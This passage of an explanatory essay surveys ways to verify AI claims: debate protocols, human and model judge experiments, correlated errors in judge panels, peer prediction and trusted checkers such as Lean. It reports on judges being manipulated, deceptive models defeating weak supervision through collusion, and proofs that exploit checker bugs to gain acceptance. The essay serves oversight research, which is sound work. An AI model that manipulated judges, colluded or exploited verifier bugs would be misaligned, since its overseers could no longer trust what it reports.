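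Random proteins don't help when the two models almost always agree. If their predictions differ for one protein in a million, a sample of a few thousand will probably include none that separates them. Canetti and colleagues designed a way for the provers to supply random proteins on which the models differ, with evidence that the selection is fair. When models are compared by their share of wrong predictions over all possible inputs, the chosen model's error rate is, with high probability, at most $1+\varepsilon$ times that of the better one, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. The learner still looks up the true answer only once, whereas a learner with a single prover would have to look it up for almost every input.

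If the provers know nothing in advance about the models or the truth, their work can grow exponentially with the length of the inputs, and Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method avoids this. The provers must also know the experimental results they report, so somebody must have run those experiments. If both provers were honest but misinformed in the same way, they would not disagree, and the researcher would run no experiment.

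### Flaws that neither debater can find

The theorem about debate assumes that an honest debater can always find the false step in an opponent's argument. Barnes and Christiano's human debates gave them reason to doubt this. A dishonest debater could often make an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, but neither could find the error. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

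A simplified version of one of their examples uses a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors may be infeasible. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, splits the range where its smallest factor could lie into two halves, and claims that neither half contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these two claims is false, but knowing which would be a step towards factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses at each division, the chance that the first ten guesses are all right is one in 1,024.

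The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because true conclusions often need them too. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one debater says it is sound and the other says it must contain a mistake. If the judge checks a random step, it will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one. Something similar could happen with Drug D if Alice defends the result with thousands of lines of statistical code that adjust for age, smoking and missing data. Bob may be confident that the result is too good, because similar drugs have failed, but still be unable to identify the faulty line.

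One solution is to require debaters to write out the complete argument in steps that a person can judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead shifts the burden of finding the error to the prover. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only gives a probability for each one. Alice then has to pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins. In the factoring example, Bob could give each half a 50% chance of containing no factor, and Alice would have to show which figure is wrong and in which direction. That is as hard for her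 as finding the flaw was for the honest debater.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this with not much more computing power than Alice. Their construction runs Alice's strategy repeatedly against Bob's estimates until that strategy finds no more errors. An honest Bob then wins on average against a dishonest Alice, even when the subclaims are obfuscated. An honest Alice also wins against any Bob if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion.

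A rough calculation shows why stability matters. Suppose a conclusion requires 50 independent premises to be true. If Bob rates each at 99% instead of 100%, Alice can hardly prove any single rating wrong, but the probability of the conclusion falls to 61%. Now suppose a conclusion requires only three of five independent pieces of evidence to hold, each 90% likely. Its probability is 99.1%, and if Bob lowers every rating to 89%, it falls only to 98.9%. So Alice should look for an argument of the second kind. Where none exists, the protocol rejects true claims as well as false ones, so instability makes it less useful but not less safe.

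An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. The revised paper of July 2026 corrects it, but practical problems remain. In its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute expects most real computations to contain at least one unstable step, such as interpreting the question. The proof that a suitable Bob exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time. The protocol also drops counterarguments and cross-examination, and the institute lists restoring them as an open problem. Stability often comes from independent evidence, and it can be hard to tell whether five studies are independent or all rest on one dataset.

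### Debates before human judges

Several experiments have tested whether debate moves a judge towards the truth. Most compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Consultancy stands in for ordinary AI training, in which people rate a model's answers without hearing from an opponent.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. These participants judged whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In a consultancy,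 one copy argued for a side chosen at random. Each method had 448 sessions, and the judges gave a verdict before and after each one.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten subjects that most people know little about, including supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They designed the study so that about half of the judges would start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each person chose between two specific statements, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

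| Judges | Debate: correct before and after | Consultancy: correct before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, all | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, all | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both studies, but consultancy didn't. In the COVID-19 study, debate's lead over consultancy was clear for judges with mainstream views, but the 4.7-point lead among sceptical judges could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). A lone consultant was persuasive whether or not it was right. Only 49% of judges with a correct answer kept it when the consultant argued against it, while 75% of those with a wrong answer switched to the right one after the consultant challenged them.

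Judges still made many errors after a debate. Rahman and colleagues' judges were wrong 30% of the time, and Carro and colleagues' judges did only 7.6 points better than chance. Carro and colleagues' judges started below 50% because of the false beliefs, so their larger gain partly reflects how much there was to correct. Some of these judges were also asked about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which Carro and colleagues describe as a benefit that transfers, but the result (p = 1.0) doesn't statistically support that claim.

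The debaters in these experiments had no training in debate. Training might make them better at debating, or better at exploiting a judge. The experiments don't test the theorems, which assume perfect play, but they do show how far current models and untrained judges are from perfect play.

### Debates before model judges

People are too slow and expensive to judge every answer in AI training, so the judge may be a weaker model than the one being trained. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of the debater proposed a solution, and another, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. No model had to defend an answer it disagreed with. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct.

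The table compares this with a consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution and no critic replied. The score is macro-F1, the average of how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that always approves scores badly. The two solve rates are how often each model answers correctly by itself.

| Task | Debater (solve rate) | Judge (solve rate) | Gain from debate, in points |
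|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. Elasky and colleagues explain the split by arguing that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats its statements as claims to check. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic and the judge were about equally good at spotting wrong solutions. The judges also checked much less after seeing a critic's statements, and treated its disagreement as testimony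 to summarise. This explanation fits the data, but with only five pairs it is still a hypothesis.

Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected hardly changed. A single critique gave most of the benefit and takes less compute than a full debate. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, at least with models that had not been trained to debate.

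Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight and still benefited from a critic. A judge can therefore know much less than the prover, which is evidence against the strongest form of the knowledge problem. But these judges had all the information they needed. A critic that finds an input on which a program fails can give the judge that input to work through. The text about Drug D contains nothing that a judge could check in this way.

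Carro and colleagues found mixed results when models judged their debates about science and technology. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance (p = 0.07). These models had no instilled false belief, so they started far above the human judges and had less to gain. Unlike in Elasky and colleagues' study, one debater always had to argue for the false statement, which probably made a knowledgeable judge easier to mislead. Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges, which helped human judges more than model judges.

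Rahman and colleagues got better results from model judges instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were 78.5% accurate after debates about COVID-19, compared with 69.8% for the same kind of judge without a persona and 70.1% for people. So the evidence doesn't support a general rule that debate helps people but not models.

Earlier work suggests that much of the benefit comes from the facts debaters bring. Buhl and colleagues summarise experiments in which debate improved accuracy when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text only they could read. The gains didn't carry over to experiments in which the judge had nearly the same information. This is mildly encouraging for world claims, where the judge usually lacks facts, but in the experiments with a hidden text, the text was real and the debaters could quote it.

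### Persuasion without better evidence

Debate trains models to win over the judge, and some ways of doing that have nothing to do with truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured four of them: unnecessary length, technical jargon, logical fallacies, and anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stick to the first information they receive. They used detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and both could use only facts from the story. They then used one of the four techniques to rewrite the arguments for either the true accusation or the false one.

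Each of 369 people judged a single debate. The techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise name the culprit 60% of the time, a shift that large in favour of the liar would lower their accuracy to about 51%. The estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

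Two features of the design probably made the effect larger than it would be in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's statements unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or explain the jargon. The experiment shows that judges can be manipulated, but it did not test whether a capable opponent could undo the manipulation.

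A debater can also steer a judge with true statements by choosing which facts to present, how to frame them and in what order. The debater has this freedom because many different arguments would win. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that small biases of this kind can build up over many rounds without changing the verdict. In the model, checking a debater's statements for persistent bias limits the effect but doesn't remove it.

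### What the judge still has to know

A judge in a debate needs enough knowledge to settle the last disputed point, which is sometimes very little. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters end up disagreeing about one inference: the "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", both of these are unique, and so the free functor is unique. A person who has never heard of functors can probably follow the logic.

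For Drug D, the knowledge that the judge needs depends on where the dispute ends.

| Last disputed point | What would settle it | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 417 had a stroke | The patient's file | The ability to read a recorded diagnosis |
| Patient 417's scan shows a stroke | A specialist's opinion | A specialist to ask, or training in reading scans |
| Doctors knew in advance who would get the drug | The trial's allocation records | An explanation of why this matters, which a debater can give |
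| The trial took place | A registry or the hospitals | A source that the prover could not have falsified |

The opponent therefore needs much of the medical knowledge that the judge would otherwise need. The opponent has to know that dropouts and allocation matter, while the judge only has to understand the opponent's objection. Cross-examination also eases a difficulty with spot checks, where the verifier needed a complete list of the right questions before it could start. But if the opponent doesn't think of a question, the judge probably won't either.

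The judge must also accept any premise that both debaters agree on, even if the judge believes it is false. Irving and colleagues warn about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. A judge who is sure that no drug can halve the risk of stroke might reject a sound argument for Drug D even after the opponent has run out of objections. Irving and colleagues argue that above some threshold of skill, a judge's limits no longer hold debate back, but they leave open whether people are above it.

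## Ensembles

An ensemble combines the verdicts of several verifiers into one, for example by majority vote. Like a debate, it can fail when its members share a mistake, and several studies have measured how often they do.

Panels are attractive because they could stop the regress, provided each member is right more often than not and the members make their mistakes independently. A false claim would then pass only if most members got it wrong at once, so nobody would have to verify that any one member is reliable.

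### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet put this argument into mathematics in 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of judges vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability $p$. The majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If $p$ is above one half, the majority's chance of being right climbs towards certainty as the panel grows. Nine judges that are each right 80% of the time are right by majority 98% of the time. If $p$ is below one half, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. Nine judges that are each right 40% of the time, perhaps because the claims concern a drug with an undeserved reputation, are right by majority only 27% of the time.

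The 98% figure assumes that the judges err independently. Suppose instead that all nine learned one false belief from the same textbooks, and it makes them all wrong about the same 10% of claims. On the other 90%, they err independently and each is right eight times in nine, so each judge is still right 80% of the time overall.

| Judges | Right by majority, independent errors | Right by majority, one shared false belief |
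|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 90.0% |

Extra judges remove the scattered errors and leave the shared ones, so this panel can never do better than 90%.

### Counting effective votes

Statisticians have a standard way to express how much a panel loses when its members' errors overlap. Let each judge err with probability $q$, and let $r$ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the judges always fail together. The share of the panel that errs on a claim then has variance

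$$\frac{q(1-q)}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

A panel of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent judges would have variance $q(1-q)/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/r$ and never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.4, a thousand judges carry about as much information as two and a half independent ones.

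In the invented panel with the shared belief, any two judges are both wrong on about 11% of claims, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.44, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

### Measured panels

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found almost exactly this number in real models. Nine judges from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair contains nearly everything a judge needs, and the correct label is the one most of 100 people chose, so these are not claims about the world. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes and limits any larger panel of this kind to about 2.6.

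The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli simulated nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges were wrong together on 51 pairs, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Pairs that people also found hard explained only a small part of the gap between the real and simulated majorities. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between them to 0.456. The two most strongly correlated judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

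The broadest evidence on world claims comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). Its largest datasets cover multiple-choice questions, mostly tests of knowledge, answered by 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. (It also compares 20 models' ratings of job applicants, which are closer to opinions.) On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of that excess would arise even without shared training, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others.

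Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even after controlling for a shared developer. When both models in an average pair from different developers were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. The regression implies about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, while a shared developer adds only two points. Small models from different families can often catch one another's mistakes on multiple-choice questions, but this advantage seems to shrink as models improve. Kim and colleagues also showed that a model grading another against its own answers accepts the wrong answers they share and rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong.

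Newer models show the same pattern on a different task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses to a prompt was better in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Some pairs test factual accuracy, but most concern quality or safety, so few of the verdicts are claims about the world. Frontier models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The average between a frontier model and a small open model was 0.07. Adding five open models to six frontier ones therefore raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83.

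The table compares the formula with both papers' figures. The rows from Hossain and colleagues use the same 400 pairs from RewardBench, a public test of judges.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes by the formula | Effective votes reported | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 72.0% |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 0.440 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 92.7% |
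| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.42 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, the six plus five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.79 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The figures match to within rounding because both papers computed them with this formula. Kohli's second estimate, which doesn't assume every pair of judges is equally correlated, is 2.16, so the average correlation is a fair summary for that panel.

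Effective votes don't predict how often the majority is right. On RewardBench, the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok had the fewest effective votes but was the most accurate, because its members were individually right 92% of the time, compared with 78% in the mixed panel. On Hossain and colleagues' safety dataset, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the three-model panel 68.0%. Their introduction's claim that mixing gave the highest majority accuracy is therefore true for the safety dataset but not for RewardBench.

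A low correlation between votes can also be misleading. In one test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on up to 20% of pairs, choosing pairs on which a biased group of judges already favoured the worse response. The majority became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the panel appeared to gain independent votes. The average correlation doesn't show whether errors are spread over the whole panel or concentrated in a group large enough to swing the vote.

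Giving judges the answer doesn't remove the problem either. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models judged solutions with access to a reference answer. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time. Laddha and colleagues attribute the tiny gain to the top judges making mostly the same mistakes.

### Fifteen models and Colombian law

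Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, ran the clearest test on world claims. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and one correct answer, without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models chose the correct answer.

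If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote of fifteen models with their average accuracy of about 75% would have been right at least 98% of the time. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so votes gathered on tempting wrong answers much as they do on right ones.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that the collective "knows" the answer but that no unsupervised rule for combining votes recovers it. The 98.4% figure is weak evidence for the first claim, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. Gemini's score is better evidence, because it got about 19 more questions right than the majority did, so the panel contained knowledge that majority voting did not recover.

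To use that knowledge, someone has to identify which member is right. On a single question, this means judging which of several conflicting answers about Colombian law is correct, which is the verifier's original problem. Choosing the best model in advance is easier, but Manrique and colleagues needed an answer key checked by legal experts to do so. Kohli makes the same point about the best judge in the nine-member panel. Weighting judges by their estimated or measured accuracy didn't solve the problem. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent prediction, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse than plain voting on another.

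### Twenty-seven programs

Software engineers faced the same difficulty forty years ago with N-version programming, first proposed in 1978. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system takes the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depended on the teams making different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program.

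The programs were very good, and six never failed. But on 1,255 cases at least two failed together, about ten times the roughly 126 expected under Knight and Leveson's test of independence, and on two cases eight failed at once. Some mistakes were common to programmers at both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer, checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot the case in which the angle is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

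Voting would still have helped. Their counts imply the following failures per million cases for a vote among three programs picked at random:

| System | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| An average single program | about 700 |
| Three programs voting, as measured | about 37 |
| Three programs voting, if failures were independent | about 1 |

A panel of three would have been about 19 times as reliable as one program, but an engineer who assumed the programs failed independently would have overstated the panel's reliability by a factor of more than 30. No such panel could have been more reliable than the six programs that never failed, but finding those six took a million cases and a reference program that already gave the right answers.

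The assumption that versions fail independently may be impossible to check for life-critical systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify it at the very low failure rates such systems need. The question matters again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes.

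### Pooling findings instead of votes

More diverse judges would help if builders could get them. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation among nine judges to 0.20 would raise them from 2.2 effective votes to 3.5. Choosing models from different companies doesn't lower the correlation this much. Adding weaker models does, but it also adds their mistakes. People aren't fully independent either. Kohli's simulated panels of ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 votes, assuming the annotators are interchangeable.

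In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) got much better results from panels by changing what the members contribute. Their jurors look for flawed steps in long solutions to competition maths problems, and each juror lists the flaws it finds and quotes the faulty passages. A moderator then merges the lists, or runs a discussion of them until the jurors agree or stop making progress. The score below is an average of two rates, weighted toward the lower one: the share of flawed steps that a judge finds and the share of sound steps that it does not flag.

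| Panel | Best member alone | Panel after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Five small and medium open models | 65.4 | 80.8 |
| Five large open models | 69.4 | 80.2 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 82.3 |
| Five frontier and open models, including GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 84.4 |

Three copies of one model gained as much as a mixed panel. This was possible because the main mistake in this task is missing something, and each run misses different things. Majority voting scored 9 to 26 points below the discussed verdict because a majority of jurors rarely flagged exactly the same step. Combining all the jurors' lists captured most of the gain and beat discussion on two of six panels. In the last row, where one member was already much better than the rest, the panel added almost nothing.

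Here the flaw is in the text rather than in a claim about the world, so a juror who points to it gives the others something they can check. For Drug D, a panel could similarly pool questions about the trial. One model's list might cover dropouts and another's might cover who knew which patients were taking the drug, so the combined list would be longer than any single model's. Checking the answers would still require the hospital's records.

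### Disagreement as an alarm

Disagreement within a panel may show when to stop, even if the panel can't be trusted to give the right answer. The wing-flap control system of the Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs and disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount, since the crew could land safely without it. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed, and neither system had to determine which program was right.

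The counterpart for AI is to accept unanimous verdicts and send the rest to a human expert. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs and right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the others. If people had settled every disputed pair correctly, accuracy would have risen from 72% to about 97%, but they would have had to judge 68% of the pairs. Results were similar for world claims in the law questions. All fifteen models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, so a unanimous answer was right at least 95% of the time, but a lawyer would have had to answer about two thirds of the questions.

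Errors get through the panel when every member shares them. Nine independent judges of that quality would be wrong in about 2 of every 10,000 unanimous verdicts, but the real judges were wrong in 9 of every 100. That rate applies to claims that arrive at random, and a prover that targeted the panel's shared mistakes would succeed more often.

### Peer prediction

Panel members may also have reasons not to report what they believe. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, rewards each member according to how well its report predicts another member's, so nobody needs to know the right answer. Under certain assumptions, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no member gains by being dishonest if the others are honest.

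Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the idea to language models. Several models answer a question. A separate and possibly much weaker model, the predictor, estimates how likely another participant's answer $B$ is, first without help and then after reading the answer $A$ that it is scoring. The score of $A$ is

$$\log \Pr(B\mid A)-\log \Pr(B),$$

added up over all the other answers. Suppose the predictor gives a 20% chance that the second model will object to the dropouts in the Drug D trial, and 50% after reading the first model's answer. The first model earns $\log 2.5\approx 0.92$. If its answer had misled the predictor into saying 10%, it would have lost 0.69. An empty answer changes nothing and earns nothing.

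Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants start with the same expectations, honest answering is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. If expectations differ, the result still holds approximately for a large and varied pool. Other equilibria can give the same reward, though. If every model reported the opposite of what it believed, and the predictor knew this, the answers would predict one another equally well. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) lists a similar weakness of the 2005 scheme, which can reward uninformative reports as much as honest ones.

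In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers. They then trained it on pairs of answers that a 135-million-parameter predictor had scored high and low. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the predictor. Qiu and colleagues argue that a weak predictor can't work out the answer itself, so it relies on what it reads, and a misleading answer worsens its predictions more visibly.

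This is good evidence about honesty, but much weaker evidence about knowledge. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. In principle the method could reward a lone member who is right, because someone who understands a tricky question can often predict how others will get it wrong. The general-knowledge result suggests this doesn't happen reliably on questions of plain fact.

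Collusion is the other weakness. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, the scores penalized a single deceiver but favoured deception once two or more participants deceived. With a much smaller predictor, honest answers still scored higher when two deceived, and results were mixed when three did. The theorems cover only a participant that deceives alone.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) describes a related scheme that rewards several judges for verdicts that are informative about one another's, then trains a model to match their majority. This may keep the judges honest, but the majority vote will still contain any mistakes they share.

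Even if the Drug D trial never took place, fifteen honest models reading the same text could all judge it plausible. Their reports would agree and would predict one another well, so neither a vote nor peer prediction would reveal that the trial was invented. Adding a member with different evidence, such as a clerk who can look for the patients' files, would help more than adding a sixteenth model.

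## Trusted narrow components

The clerk who looks for a patient's file only has to decide whether the file exists, not whether Drug D works. Engineers can build a checking system on this principle, in which an untrusted model breaks a claim into parts and small tools check them. Each tool is a trusted component, which people accept without further checking because it is small, proved correct or well tested. The program that checks greatest common divisors is one example. If such tools could settle every part of a world claim, nobody would need to trust the model or find a judge with broad knowledge.

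### What each tool can settle

| Tool | Why people trust it | What it can settle about Drug D | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator or short program | It follows fixed rules, and anyone can repeat the sum | 30/600 is half of 60/600 | Whether 30 and 60 are the right numbers |
| Proof checker | Its core is small enough for experts to read | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions are true |
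| Registry or database | Its operator has no stake in the claim | Somebody registered a trial of this design on a given date | Whether the trial went ahead as described |
| Digital signature | Nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key | The hospital signed this file, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the hospital recorded the truth |
| Instrument or experiment | Technicians have tested it on samples with known values | This tablet contains the stated dose | Whether the patients took their tablets |

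An invented trial could pass all of these checks. The manufacturer registers a trial, and a dishonest clinic signs 1,200 made-up files with totals of 30 and 60. No tool in the table can confirm that the patients existed. The tools also cannot show that the measurements were sound, since a hospital can correctly sign a scan that missed a small stroke. They cannot show that the result holds for patients the trial excluded, such as people with kidney disease. They do make the fraud harder, because a prover that could once invent the trial alone now needs an accomplice with a signing key.

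### Why weaker tools are easier to trust

*Trusting the Verifier*, from TPTP, a project that maintains test problems for theorem-proving software, states the principle behind this design. A weak system can be trusted more than a strong one because it settles only small steps. If it is too weak to confirm a correct step, the verifier wrongly rejects a good argument, and the prover has to write the argument out in more detail. A more powerful system has more room for errors, and a faulty one may accept a false step.

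Lean, a programming language in which people and AI models write proofs that a computer can check, follows this principle. The software that helps them find proofs runs to millions of lines, but nobody has to trust it, because every finished proof goes to the kernel, a program of about 5,000 lines that only decides whether a proof establishes a given statement. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), which applies Lean to patent questions, gives three reasons to trust the kernel: it is short enough to audit, it uses no rules of thumb, and it always gives the same answer to the same question.

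Even short programs have bugs. At the rates Yampolskiy cites, 5,000 lines would contain 12 to 250 bugs before testing, though probably few of them would let a false statement through. Lean's release notes of July 2026 describe a bug that allowed a malicious program to get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, true or false. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) recounts that a widely publicised "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, gained verified status that summer. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the bug report.

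Lean's release notes of September 2026 list three more ways to make Lean accept a false proof, which an OpenAI researcher found with the company's internal models. One used a memory bug in the software that the kernel runs on and worked only on computers with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The same release requires a newer arithmetic library because older versions contain bugs that can occasionally make Lean's results wrong. The trusted component therefore includes more than the 5,000 lines that experts read.

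One defence is to run several checkers. A June 2026 presentation from Lean lists kernels that different people wrote in different languages, and notes that disagreement between them exposes bugs that none would catch alone. This worked for one of the September bugs, but nanoda, the main outside checker, accepted the false proof that exploited another. The Collatz "disproof" had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which didn't have the July bug but had an unrelated one, and a single proof can exploit both. The model of the gaps predicts that two checkers with independent faults protect well against random errors, but much less well against a prover that looks for both faults.

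Another defence is to prove the checker correct. *Lean4Lean*, a checker for Lean proofs written in Lean itself, comes with a proof that parts of it are correct, and the work exposed one bug. Kang and Kim note that such a proof still depends on the consistency of the theory behind it, so the regress does not quite end.

A small checker can still accept false proofs. Firsov and Livshits's *The Ouroboros of ZK* lists the programs that several blockchain systems use to check cryptographic proofs about transactions. The shortest, for a system called Linea, has 948 lines. A 2023 audit found that this program calculated a supposedly random question without using all the relevant messages from the prover, so a dishonest prover could prepare for the question and forge proofs.

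*The Industrialization of Noise* concludes that automated checkers merely move the trust problem into software that AI systems can already exploit. This seems too pessimistic, though the threat is real, especially where training rewards a model for accepted proofs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on an older bug that made Lean report success although the kernel had not checked a complete proof in the ordinary way. But all three September bugs needed deliberately constructed input, and programmers traced each to a particular piece of code and repaired it, which nobody can yet do for a false belief in a language model.

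### Signed data

A digital signature lets a verifier rely on a source without contacting it. For example, a hospital uses a secret key to compute a short code from a question and its answer, such as "Did patient 417 have a stroke?" and "yes". Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if somebody has changed the answer.

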